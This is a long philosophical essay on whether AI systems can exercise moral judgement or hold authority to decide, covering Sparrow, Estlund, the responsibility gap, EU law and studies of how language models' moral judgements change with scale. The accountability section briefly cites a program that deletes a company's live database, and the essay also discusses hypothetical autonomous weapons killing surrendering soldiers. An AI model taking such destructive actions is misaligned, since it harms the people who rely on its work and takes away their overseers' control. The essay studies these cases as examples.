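In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argued that existing AI systems are excellent at reckoning, a kind of informed calculation, which he distinguished from judgment. The University of Toronto summarises his account of judgment as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. Smith differs from Weizenbaum in treating judgment as dispassionate, so a system could lack judgment in his sense without lacking any particular emotion.

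On his account, a reckoning system lacks commitment to the world. It works on representations, such as words or numbers in a file, and leaves people to worry about whether they match anything real. Someone who judges takes responsibility for getting the things themselves right. Suppose a baby's hospital record gives a weight of 70 kilograms instead of 7, and a program correctly calculates the drug dose for 70 kilograms. A nurse checks the record against the baby in the cot, because she is responsible for the baby's treatment.

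The hospital could give the program a camera and a rule that it must look at the patient whenever a recorded weight seems odd for the patient's age. Smith could answer that the program looks only because somebody built it to, and that it has nothing at stake if the baby dies. But that is a different complaint from saying that the program never checks its records against the world. Failing to check leads to mistakes that a nurse would catch, but a program that checks as often as she does may avoid them all, even if it doesn't care.

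Smith also worries that people impressed by reckoning will come to expect less of human intelligence, according to a description of the book carried by the bookseller Eyrolles. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, of Yale and Bologna, raised a similar concern in *Qual è la morale dell'Intelligenza artificiale*, a 2026 article in the Italian magazine TPI. He thinks people mistake performance for understanding. A dishwasher washes plates better than he does, he says, but it doesn't "know" how to wash, and a system that can diagnose a tumour doesn't understand what it is doing either. Using an algorithm to shorten hospital appointments may be useful, but efficiency has replaced judgement if staff begin to think that a good appointment is a short one.

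The dishwasher is a slightly risky comparison for Floridi, because nobody minds that it doesn't understand what it is doing as long as the plates come out clean. He needs to explain why understanding should matter more in medicine than in washing up. His answer is that people who confuse the two end up handing over responsibility along with the task, and he thinks nobody can delegate responsibility.

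### Practical wisdom and practice

Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, which can serve any end. He observed that a young man can excel at geometry, but nobody expects him to have practical wisdom, because it concerns particular situations and he hasn't experienced enough of them. Aristotle also held that people become just by doing just things, as they become builders by building.

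Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, use another of Aristotle's distinctions to argue against moral machines. In *poiesis*, or making, the goal is a product that exists apart from the maker. In *praxis*, or action, the goal is to act well, which cannot be separated from the person who acts. Winning at chess is external to the player, so a program can achieve it. Being generous is not external, because even a useful gift isn't generous unless someone meant it as a gift. Sison and Redín add that a machine with ethical rules is still following an algorithm to choose means to a goal that people gave it.

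That last argument may prove too much, since people cannot depart from the workings of their own brains either, and most of us still think they sometimes choose their ends. Aristotle's account of practice is also uncomfortably similar to machine learning, in which a model goes through many cases and adjusts the weight it gives each feature as it is corrected. If wisdom required only experience of particular cases, a model might be wiser than any magistrate. But Aristotle also required a virtuous person to know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a settled character. Even a model that behaved very steadily might not be choosing anything for its own sake.

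If judgement grows through use, managers who leave hiring to software, and officials who leave benefit claims to it, will get less of the practice that would make them good at judging. This is a worry whatever machines turn out to be. In *Practical Wisdom* (2011), the psychologist Barry Schwartz and the political scientist Kenneth Sharpe describe a case in which sentencing guidelines took over the same part of a judge's work. Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania, had to sentence a man who had lost his job and robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. She gave him less than the minimum in the guidelines and let him go out to work during the day. The prosecution appealed, a higher court made her impose the minimum, and she resigned.

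Floridi goes further, telling TPI that people who delegate moral decisions lose the capacity to be moral subjects, not their efficiency at deciding. He compares delegating these decisions to asking someone else to do your loving for you.

People can practise elsewhere, with their children or their neighbours, but this may not be enough, since for many adults work is the main place where they have to be fair to strangers. A harder objection concerns the defendants. If a model would jail fewer harmless people than the judges do, it seems hard to justify keeping those people in jail for the sake of the judges' characters. Courts might let judges practise on cases the model has already settled, as pilots train in simulators, although judges would probably learn less from decisions that affect no one. Aristotle gives us a reason to look for a loss of skill, but finding out how much people actually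 lose would take empirical research.

### Sparrow on moral authority

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live another ten years in worse health. Adam consults an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethicists would advise, follows that advice, and sleeps well.

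Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a trusted garage diagnose his car. Brian and Charles behave sensibly, but Adam seems shallow. Sparrow, following the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, argues that anyone competent could do Brian's sum for him, but nobody else can settle Adam's dilemma. If Adam later thinks he did wrong, he will be the one who feels remorse, and it will not comfort him that the app was good.

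The example is a reason not to defer to anyone, whether machine or person, because Adam would be just as shallow if he telephoned the ethicists and did whatever they said. Sparrow argues separately that a machine is a worse adviser than a person. He says that two people can use the same words about a dying parent when only one of them has something to say. A remark can be profound when it comes from someone who has lived by it and banal when it is printed on a tea towel. The difference is whether the speaker can "stand behind" the words, which depends on the life he has led and on others being able to hold him to what he says. Sparrow calls this moral authority, and it is distinct from a right to decide, since a widow may have great moral authority on the subject of grief without having the right to decide anything for her neighbour.

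Machines have no such lives, so he thinks they can advise us only as a book can. He also thinks they lack the faces and bodies that we use to tell wisdom from glibness. Requiring a face and body seems too strong, since people have found wisdom in letters from friends they could not see and in authors dead for centuries. But those writers had lived the lives behind their words, so these examples don't count against requiring a life. A chatbot that had read thousands of accounts by bereaved children could pass on what they had learned, but the authority would be theirs.

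Sparrow accepts that a machine's decisions can have better or worse consequences and show people more or less respect, so his view doesn't imply that its decisions are bad. He concludes that the designers and users are the ones doing the ethics, and that they will sometimes have a strong reason not to use the machine at all.

### Agents without minds

Floridi himself made one of the best-known arguments on the other side. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), he and Jeff Sanders defined a moral agent without mentioning minds. An agent must be interactive, meaning that it and its surroundings affect each other; autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without an outside prompt; and adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which it does so. If such an agent can cause moral good or evil, Floridi and Sanders count it as a moral agent.

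Suppose a program manages a hospital's medicines and learns from experience what to order. It starts keeping less insulin in stock, and a patient dies as a result. Nobody intended or foresaw this. Floridi and Sanders would say that the program has done something evil and should be corrected or taken out of service. They would call it accountable, meaning that it is the source of the action, but not responsible in the sense that would justify blame. Their definition of a moral agent therefore requires less than the usual one.

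Sison and Redín object that interactivity, autonomy and adaptability all come in degrees and do not explain what makes an agent moral. They have a point, since the same three features could describe a program that trades copper. Floridi and Sanders would say that an agent is moral because it can cause good or evil. But the two sides do not really contradict each other. A mindless program can do harm, and someone can rank it against other programs by moral standards, even if it has never judged anything. Floridi could therefore consistently write the paper in 2004 and compare AI to a dishwasher in 2026. The paper does undermine any suggestion that nothing morally important has been done unless someone has made a judgement.

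### The moving line and the force of habit

Critics also complain that the line between judgement and calculation moves whenever machines improve. People once thought that strong chess took insight. Once computers could play it well, many decided that chess had been calculation all along. AI researchers call this pattern the AI effect. If "judgement" just means whatever machines can't do yet, the view is true by definition and therefore uninformative.

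Weizenbaum has a good defence, because he never based his view on a task that computers couldn't do. In 1976 he conceded that a computer's intelligence might have no limit, and in his book he warned against arguing that something is impossible for computers merely because nobody yet knows how to program it. Sparrow doesn't rest his case on a task either. But if no achievement by a machine could count against the view, then machines' failures can't be used as evidence for it. People who do claim that machines lack some ability, for example that a machine will never notice when a rule has stopped making sense, are more open to the charge. They could answer it by saying in advance what a machine would have to do to change their minds.

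Another objection is that people often decide mechanically too. A tired official who gets through forty files before lunch is probably applying a rule of thumb. Goldberg's formulas reproduced clinicians' diagnoses well enough to be more accurate than most of the clinicians. If judging requires lived experience and full attention to the particular case, many human decisions are not judgements either, and it is unfair to compare thoughtful people with mechanical computers.

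Aristotelians have a partial answer, since they never opposed habit to judgement. A kind person doesn't deliberate before helping someone who has fallen over. Her habit comes from many earlier occasions on which she paid attention, and she can stop and think if something looks odd. The official could also stop and think, but a formula could not unless somebody had provided for it. Some officials never do, though, and Arendt's complaint was about highly educated people who didn't. Supporters of this view should probably admit that where staff already work through a checklist without stopping to think, replacing them with a program removes very little judgement.

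### What the view predicts

Some versions of the view imply that a system that has only learned which features usually go with which answers will fail when an unfamiliar feature matters. For example, a program that plans flood rescues might send uniformed crews to the most crowded district first. But that district might be crowded with refugees from a military government, who hide from anyone in uniform. Someone who has been afraid of soldiers, or can imagine it, might see the problem at once.

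Researchers can test this prediction by writing cases unlike any the system has met and checking whether it responds to the feature that matters. Researchers who test moral competence try to do roughly this. Because people also fail in strange situations, repeated failure would support this version of the view only if machines failed more often than people do, or in ways that thoughtful people would not. Repeated success would count against it, though it is hard to be sure that a case is new to a model trained on a large part of the internet.

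Other versions predict no difference in behaviour at all. The machine might do exactly what a wise person would do in every case, however strange, and explain itself just as well, but still not have judged, because it does not care or has no life behind its words. No behavioural test can support or refute this claim. Let J be the hypothesis that the machine judges, C the hypothesis that it merely calculates, and B any record of what it does. By Bayes' theorem:

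P(J | B) / P(C | B) = [P(J) / P(C)] × [P(B | J) / P(B | C)]

The left side is the odds that the machine judges, given the record. These equal the odds before seeing the record, multiplied by how much likelier the record is if the machine judges than if it merely calculates. If both hypotheses predict the same behaviour, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Harder cases and longer conversations don't help. Asking the machine whether it cares doesn't help either, because its answer is more behaviour, and a language model has learned from text by people who do care.

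Sparrow accepts something close to this. He says that no amount of output from a machine would remove our doubt about whether the output reflects its inner state. He thinks we normally see remorse in other people's faces rather than infer it from evidence. Before we could properly say that we see remorse in a machine, it would need an expressive body and a place in our daily lives, and he suspects that it would then be unclear whether it was a machine.

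A difference can be real even if behaviour never reveals it. A will forged in a dead woman's name is still a forgery even if every word is what she would have written, and the evidence for that lies in how it was made. Similarly, engineers might look inside a machine and find that it only retrieves stored answers, and few people would then say that it had judged. If they found something more elaborate, they would still need to know what caring or commitment consists of to say whether the machine had it, and philosophers disagree about that.

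Anyone who says that the behaviour would be identical cannot consistently warn that machines will decide badly, because they have granted that the machine would send the right rescuers to the refugees and give the baby the right dose. Their case for leaving the decision to people must then rest on what people lose when they stop deciding, or on who has the right to decide.

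## The view that a decision needs someone with the authority to make it and answer for it

People who hold the fifth view can accept that a machine decides correctly, and even that its decisions are morally right, and still deny that it has the right to make them. They think it is in the position of a retired judge watching a trial from the public gallery, who may see more clearly than the jury that the defendant is guilty but has no right to convict him. Most of them add that somebody must be able to answer for a decision afterwards. That is a separate demand, because a minister may have the right to sign an order and then refuse to explain it.

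### "What makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the political philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that some people should be in charge because they know best. He replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by command. He grants that political questions have better and worse answers, and that some people know the answers better than others, but he thinks this does not settle who should rule.

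His first example is medicine. A doctor's expertise makes it sensible to consult her, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. A brilliant surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient would wrong him even if the operation went well.

Most citizens never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis. Estlund thinks expertise could be that basis only if the claim to expertise were acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Reasonable views include many mistaken ones, but not crazy or vicious ones. Even if the pope had direct access to God's will, atheists could reasonably doubt it, so Catholic doctrine would not justify coercing them.

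Estlund applied this test to educated voters in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan. People with more education might share some trait that makes them overlook moral considerations, and researchers can control only for the traits they have thought of. A reasonable doubt of this kind is enough to block the claim to rule, even if the doubt is mistaken. A similar doubt applies to a model whose training data may contain a bias that no auditor has looked for.

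How well a machine passes the test probably depends on the kind of knowledge claimed for it. Anyone can check how often a bail model correctly predicted that a defendant would come to court, but there is no similar check on how a court should weigh jailing people against missed hearings. Estlund's test might therefore allow a court to use the model's forecasts but not to let the model set the level of risk at which people go to jail.

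Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" seems a better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming that democracy is right. But Estlund doesn't rely on numbers alone. He says that if only fairness mattered, governments could flip a coin, which treats everyone equally by giving no one any influence over the result. People obey democratic decisions partly because the procedure does better than chance.

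His model is the jury. After a properly conducted trial, the jailer must hold a convicted man even if the jury was wrong, and a vigilante who knows better may not punish a man the jury acquitted. But a verdict would have little moral force if juries convicted at random. On this account, accuracy matters in choosing among procedures that people can reasonably be expected to accept, and a machine that is not one of those procedures has no authority over them, even if it is more accurate. The objection would disappear if no reasonable person could doubt the machine's reliability.

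Joseph Raz's influential theory of authority is more favourable to machines. Roughly, Raz held that someone has authority over me if I would better follow the reasons that already apply to me by obeying them than by judging for myself. A very reliable machine could meet that condition. Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, reports Stephen Darwall's objection that Raz does not distinguish expertise from authority clearly enough. For example, I may be foolish to ignore a good pension adviser, but I haven't disobeyed her, because her expertise gives her no authority over me.

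Peter also doubts that sufficiently robust expertise exists on many complex political issues. *Authority and Expertise* adds that, in practice, people must identify the expert before obeying can help them, and that citizens who disagree about politics tend to have reason to trust different experts. Such citizens would probably also trust different chatbots.

### Reasons that the public can check

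People cannot reasonably accept a procedure if they cannot find out how it works. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) builds on Estlund to argue that a legitimate public procedure must let people participate in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. By "algocracy" he means a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions.

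Danaher illustrates the problem with Amazon's warehouses. An algorithm puts each product wherever there is a free shelf, so books may sit beside kettles, and workers need the algorithm to plot a route to any item. They know the purpose of the arrangement but could not run it themselves. He fears that public administration could change in the same way through a series of sensible improvements.

He thinks taxpayers must be able to examine and challenge the factors a program uses to pick out likely tax evaders, though not every line of its code. Knowing that the program does this isn't enough. Trade secrets often prevent such scrutiny, as does the government's worry that people will game the system. Even the programmers of a machine-learning model may find no clear reason for a result, and each program usually depends on others written by different teams.

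The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks the public as a whole is entitled to an explanation. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022), he argues that those who govern through computers need both a legitimate procedure and proper authority, and that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether those requirements are met. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises what this involves. The people in charge must publish the decision rules and show that the training data are suitable evidence, that the system is robust, and that it makes the right decisions for the right reasons.

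The woman in 7,000th place on the council's housing list shows why explaining a decision to one person may not be enough. The council could truthfully tell her that five years of rent payments would have put her in the top 300, but neither she nor the voters would learn from this that the builders had replaced need with a prediction about rent. *Beyond transparency* makes a related criticism of such explanations, and of publishing how the system works, because both leave citizens dependent on experts. It proposes explanations that help the public scrutinise the power behind the system.

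Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and patients were not unreasonable to take it. If a large trial showed that a bail model did better than judges, a court could make the same argument for using it without understanding it. But a defendant cannot refuse the model as a patient can refuse aspirin. A good record also does not show whether the model counts something against the defendant that it shouldn't, such as his religion.

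Danaher weighs lack of understanding against better results and possibly fairer procedures, rather than treating it as an absolute bar. He cites Tal Zarsky's argument that limiting officials' discretion can protect minorities from those officials' prejudices. He adds that programmers can build the same prejudices into the software, so the gain in fairness isn't guaranteed.

### Taking a moral claim on trust

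A machine that only gave advice would have no formal power over anyone, but people might still rely on it too much. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills imagines Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has begun to realise that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes her friend.

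Hills thinks that if the friend is right, Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but she does not yet understand why. To understand, she would have to follow an explanation, give it in her own words, and work out the answer in similar cases, such as whether the same objection applies to wearing leather. Hills thinks understanding matters because we need it to act well for the right reasons and to justify ourselves to other people.

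An official who refuses an applicant a flat because the program has always been right before is in Eleanor's position. He may know that the refusal is right but be unable to tell the applicant why. Sparrow requires the person giving moral advice to be able to stand behind his words, while Hills's argument is about the person who receives the advice.

Her argument applies only to accepting a conclusion without understanding the reasons for it, whether it comes from a machine or a human expert. A chatbot that explained the case against eating meat might help Eleanor understand it, as a good teacher would. The argument also doesn't imply that people should always work things out for themselves. David Enoch, in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), argues that if someone else's moral judgement is more reliable than mine, deferring to her can reduce the risk that I will wrong other people. This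 seems persuasive in an emergency, when a doctor who rejected better advice because she did not yet understand it would be putting her own moral improvement ahead of her patient's welfare.

### The responsibility gap

If a machine makes a disastrous decision, someone should presumably answer for it. In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argues that learning machines can leave nobody who can justly be held responsible. His argument starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. I am responsible if I burn down my house while using a candle normally, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible because I couldn't have expected that.

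A machine that keeps learning does not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The building's owner did not choose this behaviour either. It may not be a defect, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

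The example is not enough to support Matthias's argument. The owner could foresee that a lift which learns from mistakes would make some, even if she could not foresee this particular delay. We blame a man who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground, even though he doesn't know which child it will bite. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without properly advertising the danger. The argument for a responsibility gap is more convincing when everyone has taken reasonable care and the risk was worth taking.

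Sparrow made a stronger case in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and they cannot control what it learns. The commanding officer ordered it into battle, but punishing him seems unfair if the aircraft really chose its own target. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer.

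Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too young for us to hold them fully responsible. He argues that respect for an enemy requires someone to be responsible for his death, and that his relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why he died. Deploying these machines is therefore unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

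Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that armies can already assign responsibility for autonomous weapons through the military chain of command. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, says that in almost all cases some human is obviously responsible for deploying the weapon and for what follows. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does.

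The blank cheque largely answers the complaint that blaming the officer is unfair, since nobody forces him to sign. But the relatives get only part of what Sparrow thinks they deserve, because a general who has volunteered to take the blame can tell them who is responsible but perhaps not why the machine fired.

Calling a system "autonomous" can also make the people behind it harder to see. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, point out that when a program deletes a company's live database, people had chosen its training, given it permission to delete things and approved its use. But they accept that no single person controlled every step. This suggests that several people are partly responsible for using the system, though nobody is fully to blame for what it did on a particular day, which is a narrower gap than the one Matthias described.

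Institutions can narrow that gap. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, wants armies to name the people accountable at each stage and to test systems with benchmarks that developers haven't seen. He considers how such measures might have changed eight documented cases from 1988 to 2025, and finds that each measure addresses a kind of failure but none is enough alone.

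Elke Schwarz thinks that work on "responsible AI" concentrates too much on legal compliance, when an action can be lawful without being ethical. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), she traces "responsibility" to the Latin words for pledging something in return. For her, to be responsible is to answer to other people, which means seeing those affected by force as human beings rather than data points.

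Her account helps explain why a perfect technical record might not satisfy a dead soldier's family. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) similarly warns against confusing traceability with accountability. Investigators could trace the attack to one faulty sensor and still find nobody who had considered whether those men should die. Schwarz would also have us ask whether our current actions are likely to lead to a more violent future. That question is important, but it also applies to weapons that people fire themselves.

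### Could the machine matter for its own sake?

Sparrow thinks punishing a machine might make sense if it could suffer, but we would then have to care what happened to it. If an army built such robots to spare its soldiers' lives, the robots' deaths would matter too.

Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral status. Many say it is sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pain and pleasure. Others say it is having interests, and followers of Kant emphasise rational agency, the capacity to choose one's ends and act on principles. None of these accounts bases moral status on speed or stored knowledge. A newborn knows almost nothing but can be hurt, unlike a national library, which contains more information than any person could learn. Sparrow says that even a machine that made complex battlefield decisions in a fraction of a second, with far more expertise than any human,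 would not meet his conditions for responsibility.

The quality of a machine's reasoning is harder to dismiss, because some philosophers think it could be evidence of one of these grounds. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues consider it a realistic possibility that certain forms of planning, reasoning and choosing actions are enough for robust agency, and that robust agency is enough for moral status. In *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), David Chalmers treats general intelligence as some evidence of consciousness, though he thought the language models of the time were probably not conscious. On these views, the kind of reasoning a machine does matters, but doing the same reasoning faster adds nothing.

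Moral status would not give a machine authority to decide. A six-year-old has full moral status but may not sentence anybody, and a city council may allocate flats even though the council itself, unlike its members, feels nothing. So someone could consistently believe that we owe a future machine kindness and that it should not be a judge.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not depend on whether the machine has moral competence. It has exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it, or where the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must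 at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

A bank could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. The EU Court of Justice considered a version of this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scored how likely people were to repay. Lenders then made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make a contract. Otherwise, Article 22 might have covered neither SCHUFA, which only calculated the score, nor a lender that simply followed it.

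In February 2025, the same court ruled in the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had led to the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. This helps individuals challenge decisions, but it is less than the public explanation Lazar wants.

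Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires builders of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, resisting the temptation to trust them too much, and overriding or stopping them. For most of these systems, the duty was due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives these dates. Medsker and Virmani note that the EU has also withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to sue.

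These rules partly support the authority view, because a lender cannot avoid Article 22 by proving that its model is more accurate than its staff. But the exceptions allow fully automated decisions when a legislature or the person affected has agreed to them, so EU law does not always require a human decision-maker.

### Unanswerable officials and the cost of waiting for a human

Replacing a machine with a person does not guarantee that anyone will answer for the result. Kevin Jon Heller makes this point about weapons, according to *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to him. He expects autonomous weapons to be more accurate than human targeting. Convicting anyone of a war crime after a machine's mistake can be hard because nobody intended it, but a pilot who bombs a wedding by mistake may not have intended to kill civilians either,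 so the victims' families might see no trial in either case.

Civilian institutions have gaps in accountability too. Judges in many countries are immune from lawsuits over their rulings, and English juries do not give reasons for their verdicts. The jury's silence is a problem for anyone who admires Estlund's jury but demands an explanation for every machine's decision. They can reply that the court as a whole answers for the verdict, since the public can hear the evidence and the defendant can appeal. This is a good reply, but it means that the individual decision-maker need not be answerable if the institution is. A public agency could similarly answer for its software's decisions by publishing tests of the software, hearing appeals and compensating people it wrongs.

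Machines also exercise authority that people have given them. Drivers must obey a traffic light because a public body put it there under the law. But an elected council's right to allocate flats may not include the right to do it through a program that no councillor can explain. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with accuracy, efficiency or public acceptance, and that the usual theories of state legitimacy, including democratic authorisation, do not settle whether automating a decision is legitimate.

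Requiring a human decision-maker can also lead to deaths. Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer in tissue samples, meant for rural areas with no experienced pathologist. He points out that requiring an expert to check each diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose, since a place with such an expert would not need it. Suppose that 20 people in a district have lung cancer and the program would detect 18 of them. If nobody may act on its findings until a specialist approves them, all 18 could go without treatment. Where specialists are available, their approval protects patients only if they have time to check the findings.

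The authority view does not require that rule. The patients can consent to the program, as they would to a doctor, and the clinic can take responsibility for using it. Emergencies require even less authority, because a bystander may give first aid to an unconscious stranger without anyone's permission. Authority matters much more when a machine would jail people, take their children or refuse them benefits, and they cannot opt out.

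In those cases, insisting on a human judge may mean accepting that some innocent people will go to jail whom a machine would have released. If the machine were only slightly more accurate, that might be reasonable for the sake of a procedure people can understand and challenge. If the machine would halve the number of innocent people in jail, insisting on a human judge would be much harder to justify, and the legislature would do better to authorise the machine openly, with a right of appeal. Estlund's theory allows this, since a jury's authority depends partly on its tendency to get verdicts right.

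## Does moral judgement improve as language models become more capable?

Philosophers disagree about whether a very intelligent machine would become moral, and they have no such machine to examine. But researchers can put the same moral questions to language models of very different sizes. If the more capable models judge better, that is some evidence that knowledge and reasoning improve morals, though the convergence argument also requires a machine to act on what it knows. If the more capable models judge no better, the view that capability is morally neutral looks stronger.

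Researchers in these studies usually measure a model's capability by its size, which is its number of parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts). Size is only a rough guide, since a recent small model can outperform an older large one. It is much harder to decide what counts as better moral judgement, and the studies reach different conclusions partly because they define it differently.

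### Larger models and the Moral Machine

In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, participants chose who should die when a driverless car could not avoid killing someone. The researchers collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave similar dilemmas to 75 language model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. Some models counted as two configurations because they can answer either immediately or after extended reasoning, in which they first write out a long chain of thought.

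The dilemmas varied nine factors: the characters' age, gender, social status, physical fitness and species, how many there were, whether they were crossing legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether saving them meant swerving. Takemoto calculated how much each factor changed a model's choices when the others stayed the same. If a model saves a group 70% of the time when its members are young and 40% when they are elderly, the effect of age on that model is 0.3.

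The nine effects together make a profile of the model, which one can compare with the average profile of the human participants:

D = √[Σᵢ (mᵢ − hᵢ)²]

Here mᵢ is the effect of factor i on the model's choices and hᵢ is its effect on people's. The distance D is the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences between mᵢ and hᵢ. A distance of zero means every factor matters exactly as much to the model as it did to people on average.

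Larger models made moral judgements closer to people's. The distance from human judgements was roughly proportional to model size to the power −0.10, so a model with ten times as many parameters had a distance about 21% smaller. Halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times bigger. Size accounted for half of the variation between models (R² = 0.50). The small models differed a lot from one another, more than the large ones did.

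Extended reasoning also brought models' judgements closer to people's, especially for small models. Takemoto's estimates imply that it cuts the distance by about 30% for a model with one billion parameters, about 9% for one with 100 billion, and not at all for one with a trillion. Very large models may already have learned most of what extended reasoning adds. Newer models were no closer to people than older ones of the same size, but 95% of all the models tested came out in 2024 or 2025, so there was little time for a trend to appear.

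This appears to support the view that knowledge and reasoning lead to better morals. Takemoto chose the dilemmas partly because developers are unlikely to have trained models on them specifically, and the pattern appears across models from several companies. It is hard to be sure that size itself is the cause, because companies also spend more on training their larger models, and the sizes of some commercial models are only estimates.

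Supporters of the neutral view have another explanation. Larger models are better at predicting what people write, and people write a great deal about whose lives matter, so larger models should also be better at reproducing common moral opinions. They would improve in the same way at reproducing the opinions of a violent sect if the training data included enough of its members' writing.

### Is the average participant right?

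Takemoto's measure gives a model a better score the more closely it agrees with average human preferences, whether or not those preferences are good. Participants in the original experiment were more likely to save people of high status than people of low status, and fit people than large ones. Suppose one model matches these preferences on all nine factors, while a second gives no weight to status and matches them on the other eight. The first model scores zero, the best possible score, and the second scores worse, although many people would think the second model fairer. In 2017 the German government's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out choosing between victims by personal features such as age or sex. A car that followed its advice would also score worse.

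Another problem is that averaging turns disagreement between people into a moderate preference. If 80% of participants always save the larger group and 20% always save the smaller one, the effect of numbers on their combined choices is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A model that always saves the larger group has an effect of 1, so it is 0.4 away from the average even though it agrees with the majority every time. It could get closer to the average only by sometimes saving the smaller group, and it is hard to see why that would make it a better judge.

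This affects how to interpret an earlier study of 52 models, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025), which also found that larger models were closer to people, but that many models pushed human preferences to extremes. According to *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by MINT Lab, the research group that includes Seth Lazar and Daniel Kilov, GPT-4 showed effects above 0.9 where people's were about 0.6. Some philosophers defend always saving the greater number, whereas always saving the fitter person would turn a weak human prejudice into a rule. The distance measure penalises both exaggerations equally.

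Takemoto accepts that closeness to average preferences is not a universal moral standard, and notes that most participants were from Western countries. The result is also of limited use to people who judge decisions by their outcomes. A consequentialist who thinks the car should save as many years of life as possible would want to know how many years each model's choices save, and would not mind if the average participant chose differently.

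Larger models, however, did not reliably do better on *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026), a benchmark of moral reasoning, and some mid-sized models beat them. The benchmark scores how a model reasons about a moral problem rather than which conclusion it reaches, because people can often defend more than one. MINT Lab reports that experts wrote 23,018 scoring criteria for the 1,000 scenarios. Models averaged 77.5% on the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5% on those about logical reasoning. The researchers also could not predict a model's moral reasoning from its scores in science and mathematics.

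These results fit the neutral view better than Takemoto's do, and they resemble Aristotle's remark that a young man can excel at geometry without having practical wisdom. They are compatible with Takemoto's results, because a model can get better at choosing what most people would choose without getting better at explaining why. Whether larger models have better moral judgement therefore depends on which of these improvements counts.

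### Does thinking for longer help?

Speed could improve a machine's moral judgement indirectly, by giving it time to reason about a case before anyone needs the answer. Takemoto's results suggest that such reasoning helps small models agree with people. But MINT Lab describes an older study, by Ma and colleagues in 2023, in which asking models to reason step by step lowered their accuracy on a standard set of moral questions by 4%, although the same instruction usually helps with mathematics. Asking them to imagine how the case might have been different raised their accuracy by 9% to 16%. So the kind of reasoning seems to matter as well as the amount, at least for models of that generation.

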